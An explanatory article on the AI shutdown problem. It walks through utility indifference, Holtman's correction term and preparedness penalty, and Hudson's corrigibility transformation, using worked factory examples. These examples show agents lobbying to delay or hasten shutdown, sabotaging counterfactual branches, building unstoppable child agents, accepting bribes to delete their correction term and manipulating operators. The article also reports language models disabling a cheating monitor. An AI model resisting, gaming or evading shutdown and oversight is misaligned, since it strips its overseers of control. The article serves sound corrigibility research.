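# Two later proposals for the shutdown problem: Holtman's correction terms and Wentworth and Lorell's subagents

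## The shutdown problem and why the 2015 designs failed

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that pursues some goal competently, stops when its operators press a shutdown button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist attempts by authorised people to correct it or shut it down. A shutdown button is the crudest form of correction, so it is a convenient place to start. The standard statement of the problem is in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), written by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* lists what a solution would have to do, works through several designs, and shows how each falls short.

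The difficulty starts with the usual model of a rational agent, the expected utility maximiser. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each available action, the agent averages these numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability, and it takes the action with the highest average. Suppose the number is how many cars a factory builds. The factory builds no cars once it has been shut down, so any action that makes the shutdown button less likely to be pressed raises the average, provided the action takes little away from production. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no fear of death.

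A simple program is easy to stop with a button. Soares and colleagues note that the problem arises once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the operators out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button. They think penalising these actions would leave the motive in place. An agent that gains by staying on, and is penalised for deception, has a reason to search for ways of influencing its operators that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They would prefer a system that never runs this search.

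They also doubt that uncertainty about the goal would help. Their example is an agent that is meant to maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not yet know what produces it. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

### The five requirements

In the paper's model, the agent takes a first action, a1. The operators then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which before taking a second action, a2. The programmers supply a utility function U_N for the normal goal and another, U_S, for shutdown. The paper assumes both are given, although shutdown is hard to define. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its machinery.

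The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function that meets five requirements:

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds child agents (separate machines or programs), and turns itself into successors (later versions of itself), only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
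5. Otherwise, the agent pursues the normal goal.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score the agent by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. The agent's behavior then depends on how many points a shutdown earns. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 points and the chance of a press is one half. If shutdown is worth 10, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, while giving up one point of production to make a press impossible has a value of 99, so the agent blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 200, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 150 and guaranteeing a press has a value of 200, so the agent seeks its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They regard the second as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause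 harm to make the operators press it.

A value of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only while normal operation is worth 100. If an initially indifferent agent wins a lottery, a press would leave it worse off.

John Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a more general reason why no fixed value will work. Suppose there are two outcomes in which the button is not pressed, A1 and A2, where A2 is better, and one outcome in which it is pressed, B. A useful agent will spend resources to get from A1 to A2. A corrigible agent will spend nothing to move between B and either A1 or A2, in either direction. An agent that is both can't be indifferent between B and each of the other two, because it would then be indifferent between A1 and A2, and it prefers A2. So it must have no ranking between some pairs of outcomes, whereas a standard utility function ranks every pair.

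*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems in the same spirit, showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that such arguments need substantial further assumptions to show that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

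### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had a way around the fixed value: let the value of shutdown move with the agent's prospects. The technique is called utility indifference. It adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent expects the same score whether or not a press comes. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if there is no press, and U_S plus a correction if there is one. The correction is

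E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

E stands for an expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and the a1 after the semicolon means "when the first action is a1". The first half is the score the agent expects on the normal goal after action a1, given that the button is not pressed. The second half is the score it expects on the shutdown goal after the same action, given that the button is pressed. When the button is pressed, the agent gains the first amount and loses the second.

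With the earlier figures of 100 for normal operation and 10 for shutdown, the correction is 90. Pressing the button then yields 10 + 90 = 100, the same as not pressing it. If the agent wins its lottery and normal operation becomes worth 500, the correction rises to 490, so both outcomes are worth 500. The correction also lets the design avoid Wentworth's argument, because the same shutdown is worth 100 after one first action and 500 after another, so B no longer has a single place in the ranking.

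The correction depends only on a1, which the agent has already taken when the button is pressed, so it cannot affect the choice of a2. After a press, the agent does whatever scores best on the shutdown goal, which satisfies requirement 1. Before the press, the total expected value of each first action is E[U_N | not pressed; a1], whether or not the button is then pressed. The agent will therefore not give up any of that value to change the probability of a press.

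Until it observes the button, the agent behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is certain the button won't be pressed. This behavior appears to meet requirement 5, but it also causes both failures.

### The gamble with the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a coin toss worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5, but one that first builds an arm to press its own button on tails expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

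Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) rebuilt the example in a simulated car factory, where the consequences are easier to see. The agent normally makes 10 cars in a time step. In one step it may gamble instead, after building an arm that will press the button if it loses. It makes 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses. Building the arm takes no resources.

If the chance of winning is 30%, the gamble produces an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6 cars in that step, compared with the 10 that the agent could have had for certain. But the corrected agent maximises the average given that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the agent has won, so the agent treats the gamble as a certain 20 cars.

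In the 70% of cases in which the agent loses, the arm presses the button and the correction is added to the agent's score. The first part of the correction is the normal-goal score given no press, which is 20, and the second part cancels whatever the agent expects from the shutdown goal. The agent therefore scores 20 whether it wins or loses, even though the factory has made nothing when the agent loses.

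The odds of winning don't affect the decision of an agent with the 2015 correction, so it would gamble on a 1% chance as readily as on a 30% chance. In Holtman's simulation, this agent gambled at every probability he tried, from 30% to 70%. An agent with no correction gambled only at 70%, because it took into account the production it would lose if the shutdown button were pressed.

This breaks requirement 3. The same reasoning in reverse breaks requirement 2, because the agent would have a reason to remove an arm that somebody else had built to press the button after a win. The paper's more worrying cases involve people instead of arms. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events go badly, so that the operators press it. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down after what it considers very good news has an incentive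 to change the operators.

### Machinery that does not stop

The second failure concerns requirement 4. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, about to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. The agent can write software that halts safely when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is very slightly quicker to write.

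Suppose the stoppable version scores 100 on the normal goal and 50 on the shutdown goal, and the unstoppable version scores 101 and −1,000,000. If a press comes after the agent has chosen the stoppable version, the correction is 100 − 50 = 50, which added to the shutdown score gives a total of 100. If a press comes after it has chosen the unstoppable version, the correction is 101 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,101, and the total is 101. The agent therefore chooses the unstoppable machines. The paper proves that it would do so however small the gain on the normal goal and however large the loss on the shutdown goal. Similarly, when the agent rewrites its own code, it will not accept the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour.

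Unlike the gamble, this failure doesn't require a peculiar link between the button and the agent's luck. The second half of the correction stops the agent from seeking a press for the sake of the shutdown goal by offsetting every loss on that goal, including losses the agent has caused. An agent that acted exactly like a normal-goal maximiser before the press would have to choose the quicker software, so requirement 5, read strictly, conflicts with requirement 4.

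The paper leaves open how much an agent should be willing to give up to stay stoppable. Telling it to put this above everything else would not work, because it could use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the failure with the shutdown machinery, but it still leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and so to take bad gambles.

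### Conditioning and do()

"Corrigibility" treats the gambling as the easier of the two failures to fix. The paper suggests that some form of counterfactual reasoning might prevent it, and compares the agent's behaviour with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

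The vertical bar in the correction stands for conditioning. Conditioning on "not pressed" means keeping only the cases in which no press happens. If the agent has arranged for a press to follow every loss, conditioning on "not pressed" discards all the losses.

The alternative is an operation from the study of causation, written do(button = unpressed). It sets the button from outside and leaves everything that happened earlier unchanged. The agent then calculates what would follow if the button stayed up whatever anyone did to it. The gamble still loses 70% of the time and the arm still swings, but the button stays up.

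| Cars the agent expects from that step | No gamble | Gamble with the arm, 30% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 6 |
| Conditioning on no press | 10 | 20 |
| With do(button = unpressed) | 10 | 6 |

With do(), the arm has no effect on the sum, so the agent declines the gamble. Holtman also found a technical problem with conditioning when he extended the correction to a model with many time steps. If the agent can predict a press with certainty, the event "no press comes" has probability zero, so the expected value given that event is undefined.

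A version of utility indifference built on do() predates both of the later proposals. Jessica Taylor, in *Two Problems with Causal Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, imagines a hidden die roll. With a tiny probability ε, an invisible mechanism holds the button up; with the same probability, it pushes the button down; otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases. In the 2015 notation, it maximises roughly

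ε × ( q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)] )

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the normal goal. In the only cases that count, force on the button does nothing, so the agent has no reason to push it or to guard it.

Taylor then gives two reasons why the design still fails. The first is that the agent acts as if whether the button is pressed had nothing to do with whether people intend to press it, so anybody with more ordinary beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and lose. The second, which is worse, is that the cases that count include some in which the operators try to press the button, find that it will not go down, and turn to other means such as bombs. That would hurt the normal goal, so although the agent leaves the button alone, it has a reason to prevent this outcome, for instance by manipulating the operators psychologically.

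Using do() doesn't by itself fix the failure with the machinery either. If do() replaces both conditions in the 2015 correction, the second half still compensates the agent for whatever it loses on the shutdown goal. Taylor's formula has much the same problem when q is close to 1. When q is one half, the formula does penalize the agent for unstoppable machines, but it also gives the shutdown goal as much weight as the normal goal before anyone has pressed the button, which is hard to reconcile with requirement 5.

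Two later proposals address these failures. In a paper first published in 2019 and revised in 2020, Koen Holtman mainly tried to fix the second failure, the loss of shutdown behaviour in successors and child agents, though he also tried to avoid some of the incentives to manipulate the button. His design keeps the idea of a correction but changes how the agent calculates it. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to fix both failures with an agent made of two internal parts that each reason with do() and each hold a veto.

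## Holtman's correction term and the timing of the button press

Holtman developed his design in the same simulated factory as the gamble with the arm. The factory can make petrol or electric cars. People at first prefer petrol cars because they are cheaper, but the drawbacks eventually become clear and people press a button that tells the agent to stop making petrol cars. A new petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the press and −2 after it. An electric car always earns 1 point. "Shutdown" here means a switch to electric cars, and the agent scores higher the later the switch comes.

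If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth time step. In each step the agent can make ten cars of either kind, or make nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one round of lobbying moves the press. Holtman represents a superintelligence in this small setting by having the simulated agent predict its world perfectly and always find the best plan.

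### How the correction works

Each goal is a reward function, which scores one step at a time. The agent maximises the sum of these rewards, with each step counting for 0.9 as much as the one before. R_N is the reward function for the normal goal and R_S the one for the shutdown goal. The agent's full reward function, R, combines them:

| When | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| Before the press | R'_N |
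| In the step right after the press | R_S + f_c |
| In every later step | R_S |

R'_N is R_N plus the preparedness penalty, which plays no part in the examples below. The correction term is

f_c = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

Here x is the state of the world when the button is pressed, excluding the agent's reward function. V is the expected total discounted reward from that state onwards, measured by the function before the comma, for an agent that acts on the function next to x. So V(R'_N, R'_N x) is the score on the normal goal of an agent that has only that goal and ignores the button. V(R_S, R_S x) is the score on the shutdown goal of an agent that has only the shutdown goal.

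Suppose the factory makes ten cars a step and runs forever. Petrol cars bring in 20 points a step, so carrying on is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. Electric cars bring in 10 points a step, so shutdown behaviour is worth 100, and f_c is 200 − 100 = 100. After a press, the agent collects 100 points from electric cars and 100 from the correction term, the same total of 200 it would have had without the press.

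Without the correction, a press after n steps gives a total of 200 − 100 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 146.9 after six steps and 152.2 after seven. Delaying the press by one step therefore adds 5.3 points, while a round of lobbying uses up at most 2 points, the value of one petrol car. Lobbying is worthwhile if one round is enough to cause the delay. With the correction, the total is 200 no matter when the button is pressed, so an agent that lobbies gives up a car and gains nothing in return.

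A fixed value for shutdown can also remove the incentive if it is exactly right. In one set of runs, the uncorrected agent stopped lobbying when an electric car earned 2 points after the press. But somebody would have to choose that figure before starting the agent, because if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about it. With f_c, the agent calculates the balance itself when someone presses the button.

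Holtman compared the two agents over a factory life of 25 steps. At a lobbying power of 0.2, the uncorrected agent lobbied once. At 0.5 it lobbied in nearly every step until the button press, and at 1 it delayed the press until the end of the run. At 2 and 5 it needed to lobby only occasionally, and the button was never pressed. The agent with f_c didn't lobby at any of these levels. It made petrol cars for six steps and then, after the press, electric cars.

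The 2015 correction also subtracted one goal's value from the other's, but it started from the action before the press. Holtman tried a version that kept this starting point and dropped the conditions about whether a press occurs. Once its lobbying power reached 1, that agent lobbied for an earlier press. If the last action before the press had made nine petrol cars, they were worth +18 under the normal goal and −18 under the shutdown goal. The subtraction therefore gave the agent a bonus of 36 points, and it lobbied to get that bonus as early as possible. f_c starts from the press itself, when those cars already exist, so neither of the values it subtracts includes them.

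### The proof and its three constraints

The proof that f_c works outside the factory works backwards in time. From the second step after the press onwards, R equals R_S, so the agent chooses as a pure R_S agent would. In the first step after the press, the agent also receives f_c, but f_c depends only on the state at the press, which the agent can no longer change, so it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice.

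The agent's total value from the press onwards is V(R_S, R_S x) from the shutdown goal plus V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) from the correction. The shutdown terms cancel, leaving V(R'_N, R'_N x), which is what a pure R'_N agent would expect from the same state.

Before the button is pressed, the agent values each action by the futures it could lead to. In each future, the agent receives reward R'_N until any press, and it values what follows the press exactly as an agent that only ever maximizes R'_N would. The two agents therefore agree on the value of each action and make the same choice.

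The proof needs three constraints:

- C1: The agent's best choice always leaves its reward function as it is. The same has to be true of a pure R'_N agent and a pure R_S agent.
- C2: Each reward function gives the same events the same score, whichever of the three functions the agent holds.
- C3: The rest of the world responds to an action in the same way, whichever of the three functions the agent holds.

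C2 is easy to meet, and all the reward functions in the paper meet it. C1 excludes worlds in which something overwrites the agent's reward function or gives the agent a large enough incentive to change it.

The result covers requirement 1, shutting down after a press, and requirement 5, pursuing the normal goal until then. It doesn't by itself cover requirements 2 and 3, which forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press. Before the press, the agent acts like one with only the normal goal, and such an agent might still have a reason to cause or prevent a press. For these two requirements, Holtman relies on arguments about how people would build the agent and its button.

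### An unused assembly line

The corrected agent can predict the button press exactly, but it still plans as a pure R'_N agent does, as if it will make petrol cars for ever. In one simulation it could stop production for a step to build a line that would make 20 petrol cars at a time. It built the line even in the sixth step, just before the press, and never used it. In the unlimited-time example, doubling petrol output raises the value of carrying on from 200 to 400, and f_c rewards the agent for those cars even though it never makes them. The same agent declined an upgrade that would have let it make 20 electric cars a step, although it was about to make electric cars for the rest of the run.

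Holtman accepts this waste as a drawback of the design. In a later paper he calls it "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government office that keeps paying solar panel subsidies until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know the subsidies don't work.

### Why tampering must be costly

The corrected agent assigns no value to the state of the button, so a very small effect on output can decide whether it tampers with the button. Holtman gave the agent one action that pressed the button and another that disabled it, and varied how many cars it could make while doing either. When tampering lowered output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When tampering had no effect, the agent was indifferent, and when tampering raised output by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button.

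Holtman's remedy is to make tampering take a lot of resources. For example, a remote operations centre could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to keep using R_N, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key from a guarded centre. It gains nothing from disabling the button in itself, so it would use those resources to make cars instead.

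That works only if tampering brings no larger benefit. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes a case where it does. An agent that wants paperclips, and plans as if the stop button had no effect on it, might consider threatening to kill people unless they help make paperclips. The threat is more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks access to the button. Guarding the button well makes this plan harder to carry out, but the agent may still think it worthwhile. Holtman suggests that overseers watch for attempts to block the button and press it first.

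The gamble with the arm is a case of free tampering. The agent with f_c decides based only on the odds. It declined the gamble when the chance of winning was 30% or 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%. This improves on the 2015 correction, but at fair odds or better the agent may still build the arm, which breaks requirement 3. If building the arm had any downside for the agent and it could take the same gamble without the arm, it would not build it.

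### Sabotage in an imagined branch

Holtman couldn't complete his proof without C3, so he asked whether an agent could gain by making C3 false. He found that it could, by building a device that reads the reward function in the agent's core and slows electric car production if that function is R_S.

In reality the device never goes off, because the agent's reward function is R both before and after the press. But the agent calculates V(R_S, R_S x) for a hypothetical world in which its reward function is R_S, and in that world the device does go off. Suppose the device halves electric production, so that V(R_S, R_S x) falls from 100 to 50. The correction then rises from 100 to 150, while the agent still collects 100 from electric cars. A press is now worth 250, compared with 200 for carrying on.

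If the press is due after six steps, the extra 50 points are worth about 27 at the start, more than the 20 points the agent loses by spending a step on the device. The agent also has a reason to bring the press forward. In the simulations, it built the device and lobbied for an earlier press.

One possible fix is to surround the core with shielding and noise generators so that no detector can tell R from R_S. Holtman finds this unsatisfying, partly because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might believe that an impossible detector would work. That belief would be enough to motivate sabotage, even if the sabotage would fail.

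Appendix B of the paper changes the correction instead. The agent's real reward function, R, stays in the core in both imagined futures, and a rule outside the simulated world makes the imagined agent act on R'_N in one and on R_S in the other. The device finds R in both futures, as it would in reality, so it can't lower the shutdown term without also lowering real production. This result is the stronger of the two because its proof needs only a version of C1, and not C2 or C3.

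### From a button to an input terminal

The factory's button allows a single change, and the designers must write the shutdown goal in advance. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces the button with an input terminal through which people can upload new reward functions as often as they like. At each upload, the agent receives a correction term equal to the value of keeping the old function minus the value of acting on the new one. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current function were permanent. He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, provided that the copy of the signal in the agent's core affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This isolation constraint closely resembles C3.

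The agent can meet both conditions and still lobby. In a second version of the factory, people who see petrol cars still coming out after an update conclude that something is broken, and after three steps they attack the factory and destroy the equipment for making petrol cars. The real agent prevents the attack by obeying the update, but the correction depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and the attack happens. In the unlimited-time example, the attack would cut the value of carrying on from 200 to about 127. The correction would then no longer make up for the whole loss, so the agent would gain by delaying the update.

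In the simulations, this agent lobbied when its lobbying power was from 0.4 to 0.8. It didn't lobby below that range, where lobbying achieves too little, or at 1 and above, where the imagined agent can hold off the attack with little effort. Holtman finds it encouraging that the more powerful agents behaved better, though their better behavior depends on how easily they could manage the people in the imagined future. He doesn't know whether the remaining incentive can ever be completely removed.

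He calls this "lobbying for other reasons", and notes that the agent does it while provably meeting all the requirements. The proof only guarantees that the corrected agent behaves like a pure petrol-car agent, which would also want to delay an update that leads to an attack. Jessica Taylor's second objection to the do() version of utility indifference has the same source, because the do() agent also plans around people whose button has failed.

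*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* produces the same behaviour without a correction term. At each step the agent reads the current reward function from the terminal and plans in an imagined world where that function scores everything forever, whatever the terminal later sends. It carries out the plan's first action in the real world, then reads the terminal and plans again. The agent gains nothing by uploading a function that gives 10^10000 points a step, because the imagined world never uses the new function. The side effects are easier to see in this version. The agent builds the petrol line because its imagined world contains no change of goal. Although it is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips, so Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and keep scrap that is easier to get close by.

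### Hudson's objection and alternative

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, argues that designs of this kind require the agent to ignore too much. The 2026 revision of *Corrigibility Transformation*, first released by Hudson (2025), makes this objection and groups Holtman's input-terminal paper with an earlier design by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. That design works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself or the signals that shut it down. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of Hudson's proposal, describes the earlier design as relying on a lack of situational awareness. A capable agent might develop that awareness.

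The objection partly applies to the input-terminal paper, whose learning agent ignores the signal in its own core when it predicts the rest of the world. The 2021 design also plans without a learned model of its own decision-making. But both agents' models still include the people, the terminal and the wiring.

The objection doesn't apply to Appendix B. There the reward function is part of the world, other things in the world may detect it and react to it, and the agent can predict the press. The machinery that does the planning stays outside the world. Holtman says the same kind of proof would work with more of this machinery inside, but he doesn't give that proof. So some of the designs use a world model without the agent's reward function or the button, but the correction term doesn't require such a model.

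Hudson proposes to let the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that pressing the button only requests an update. For each action, the agent estimates how well it would achieve the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. This estimate is the reward for the action whether or not the agent actually refuses, with a small bonus added if it accepts updates. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

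In the unlimited-time factory, making ten petrol cars while refusing updates is worth 200, and lobbying while refusing them is worth 198. The agent therefore makes ten cars, and the bonus leads it to accept an update if one comes. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible. An agent with this goal also does as well on the original goal as an agent with the untransformed version, as long as nobody requests an update and the world doesn't react to which goal the agent holds. Like Holtman's proposal, this one has the weakness that nothing discourages the agent from blocking the update signal if it loses nothing by doing so. Hudson too says that the agent should lose something by disrupting the channel.

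Both proposals also need an agent that actually maximises the reward it is given. Under *New paper*, Holtman's forum post announcing his 2019 version, a commenter doubted that a model trained with such a term would learn to always behave according to it. Holtman agreed that training might not preserve the agent's indifference exactly. He preferred to add the correction to a finished agent, but he didn't know how to do this for a neural network.

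Hudson tested the transformation on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut a model down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson told the models to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they cheated about as often. The experiment shows only that the models can follow the goal when instructed to. Hudson leaves it to later work to test whether training would instil the goal.

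## Whether Holtman's agent stays stoppable and builds stoppable agents

Requirement 4 applies both to later versions of the agent (successors) and to the separate machines it builds (child agents). Holtman's formulas treat the two very differently, because the world state x in f_c includes any machines the agent has built but leaves out the agent's own reward function. As a result, f_c compensates the agent for damage to the rest of the world but not for damage to its reward function.

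### Why the agent keeps its shutdown goal

Suppose that before the press the agent can rewrite R_S, the shutdown goal inside its reward function, and that this costs no cars. Call the rewritten goal R*_S. The agent judges the change by the reward function it holds now, so from the press onwards it expects:

- if it keeps R_S: V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)
- if it switches to R*_S: V(R_S, R*_S x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

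Only the first term depends on which agent acts after the press. It is that agent's score on the original shutdown goal, R_S. The last term is the score a faithful shutdown agent would get from the same state. A successor that serves R_S badly therefore scores lower, and f_c doesn't compensate for the loss.

In the unlimited-time factory, f_c is 100 and a faithful successor's total is 200. A successor whose goal has been rewritten so that it keeps making petrol cars scores −20 a step on the original R_S, which comes to −200. Adding f_c brings its total to −100. This is lower than the faithful successor's total, so the agent refuses the rewrite.

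Holtman proves this for any rewrite that leads the successor to choose actions that score lower on R_S. The proof assumes that there is some chance of a press, that the rewrite has no other effect on the world, and that the successor meets its own versions of C1 to C3. The simulations fit the proof. When the rewrite raised the value of a petrol car after the press from −2 to 0.5, the agent was indifferent to it, because the successor would still have made electric cars, which were worth 1. When the rewrite raised the value to 1 or more, the agent refused it.

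### Bribes and damage that no agent could stop

The proof compares two actions that are otherwise equal. To see what happens when they aren't, Holtman added a visitor called the Bribal Cat, which appears just before the third time step and offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term, f_c. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. Its successor, which had no correction term, then lobbied to delay the button press.

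The agent could also anticipate the bribe. In some runs it spent the first two steps lobbying for the button to be pressed earlier, so that the successor would do less harm by the standards of the original reward function.

With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused a bribe of 5,004 cars but accepted one of 5,006. Each car is worth 2 points, so 5,000 cars offset the penalty, and the other six are the bribe the agent accepted without it. A fixed penalty therefore protects the agent only against bribes up to a fixed size.

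If the penalty is very large, the agent might devote much of its resources to guarding its reward function against unlikely accidents, such as a giant meteorite strike. It would also be easy to extort. Anyone could get two cars from it by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was barely credible.

Some damage can happen whatever incentives the agent has. In Holtman's example, the Unstoppable Weasel chews through the wiring of the agent's core and scrambles the reward function no matter what the agent does. No agent could be corrigible in that world, so the main proof has to assume C1, the constraint on changes to the reward function. The successor proof gives a reason to expect C1 to hold in ordinary conditions, but it can't replace the assumption.

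### The preparedness penalty

f_c gives no such protection to the equipment that the agent will need after the press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this criticism of utility indifference in general, and they list Holtman's paper among its versions. They write that such agents need not have a reason to preserve apparatus used only during shutdown, or to avoid creating child agents that aren't corrigible.

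The simulated factory shows the first of these problems. A physical process was going to disable electric car production at the tenth step, and the agent could prevent this at the third step by giving up one car. An agent with no correction gave up the car. The agent with f_c alone did not, because losing electric production lowers V(R_S, R_S x) and raises f_c by the same amount. After the press, it switched to electric cars, made them for three steps, and then made nothing.

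Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and equipment that it will need for shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. The preparedness penalty, g_c, is meant to supply this incentive:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < 5, and 0 otherwise

At each step, the agent calculates how many points a second agent with only the shutdown goal would score from the current state. If that score is below 5, the first agent loses 10,000 points. With this term, the agent gave up the one car and kept its electric production.

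In 2023 a reader of the paper argued online that g_c brings back the agent's incentive to get the button pressed. The reader took g_c to be an extra reward for staying shut down after a press, added without a matching change to f_c. On this reading, the agent would value a press more than carrying on, and would lobby for one if it had enough influence. Holtman replied that g_c exists to preserve equipment, and that if it had created such an incentive, the agent would have lobbied in the simulation and the proof would have been impossible.

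The definition supports Holtman on this point. g_c is a penalty for being unprepared, and it is part of R'_N, which f_c uses to value carrying on. If the electric equipment is gone for good and the button isn't pressed, the agent loses 10,000 a step, or 100,000 in discounted terms. f_c includes the same loss when the button is pressed, so the agent can't escape the penalty by pressing it.

Holtman's appeal to the proof is weaker. The proof shows that the agent acts like a pure R'_N agent until the button is pressed, and g_c is part of R'_N. If g_c depended on when the button was pressed, the agent could want an earlier press without contradicting the proof.

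### Child agents in the factory

To test child agents, Holtman let the main agent build a second assembly line, controlled by a child agent, that could make only petrol cars, ten in each step. One version of the line stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The other cannot process the signal and makes petrol cars whatever happens. Both versions cost the same to build.

The agent with f_c alone was indifferent between the stoppable and unstoppable lines. In the imagined future where it keeps the normal goal, it never sends the stop signal, so both lines make the same number of petrol cars. In the real future, the unstoppable line does badly on the shutdown goal, but f_c compensates for this. Both lines took the same resources to build. If the stop function had required any extra, the agent would have left it out, as the 2015 agent did with its construction machinery.

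With g_c added, the agent built only the stoppable line. In the unlimited-time version, an agent with the shutdown goal and an unstoppable second line would earn 10 points a step from its own electric cars and lose 20 on the child's petrol cars. Its total would be −100, far below the threshold of 5.

Even then, the agent sent the stop signal late. The second line responds one step after the signal, so an agent with no correction sent it just before the button press to make the line stop in time. The corrected agents waited until the button was pressed, so the line made ten more petrol cars, which lost 20 points on the shutdown goal.

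Holtman also tried multiplying f_c by 0.9 and leaving out g_c. With this change, what happens after the press slightly affects the agent's decisions before it. The agent then built the stoppable line, but it also lobbied for a later press.

Neither term helps with a child agent that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so the engines lower neither the shutdown score nor anything that g_c measures. Holtman's main answer is that an advanced agent would keep control of its child agents anyway, since it can't be sure which sub-goals it will want them to pursue later. That is plausible in an unpredictable world, but it only means the agent could stop engine production. After the button is pressed, an agent whose goal ignores engines would have no particular reason to do so.

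Society could also make sure that parts with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest. Or the designers could write a penalty for unstoppable child agents into R_S or g_c, though they would have to define "stopped" and "created by the agent" without loopholes. Holtman imagines a hobby club, started and subsidised by the agent, where people build petrol engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear that the agent should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. In his conclusions, Holtman prefers a shutdown goal that makes the agent quickly accept a new normal goal, which people could write to deal with the engines directly.

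### Wentworth's test case

John Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper after a reader of his and Lorell's proposal suggested that Holtman had already solved the problem. He concluded that Holtman's approach basically didn't work. He argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue R'_N forever, so it has no reason to make its successors stoppable. He guessed that the successor proof didn't account for the part of f_c that cancels R_S.

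The proof covers the case of an altered successor. The term f_c cancels the score of a faithful shutdown agent, and an altered successor scores lower than that. But Wentworth used "successor" for any machine the agent creates, and his argument is much stronger for separate machines.

The reader pointed to the second assembly line, where the agent with f_c alone was indifferent and the agent with g_c chose the stoppable version. Wentworth replied that the agent with f_c alone should prefer unstoppable machines, and he described a case to test this. The agent chooses between two machines at the start and has no choices after that. Both machines make one petrol car per step, but one continues forever and the other switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. The reader had offered to program such a case, but the thread ends with Wentworth's description.

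Neither of them published figures for this, so the following is a new calculation from Holtman's definitions, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the button pressed after six steps. The result depends on x including the pressed button. When the agent calculates what continuing with the normal goal would have been worth, the button is still pressed in that imagined future, so the machine that reads the button is making electric cars there too.

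| Points, with f_c alone | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that reads the button |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown goal from the press onwards | −20 | 10 |
| Normal goal from the press onwards | 20 | 10 |
| f_c (normal minus shutdown) | 40 | 0 |
| Total from the press onwards | 20 | 10 |
| Total from the start | 20 | 14.7 |

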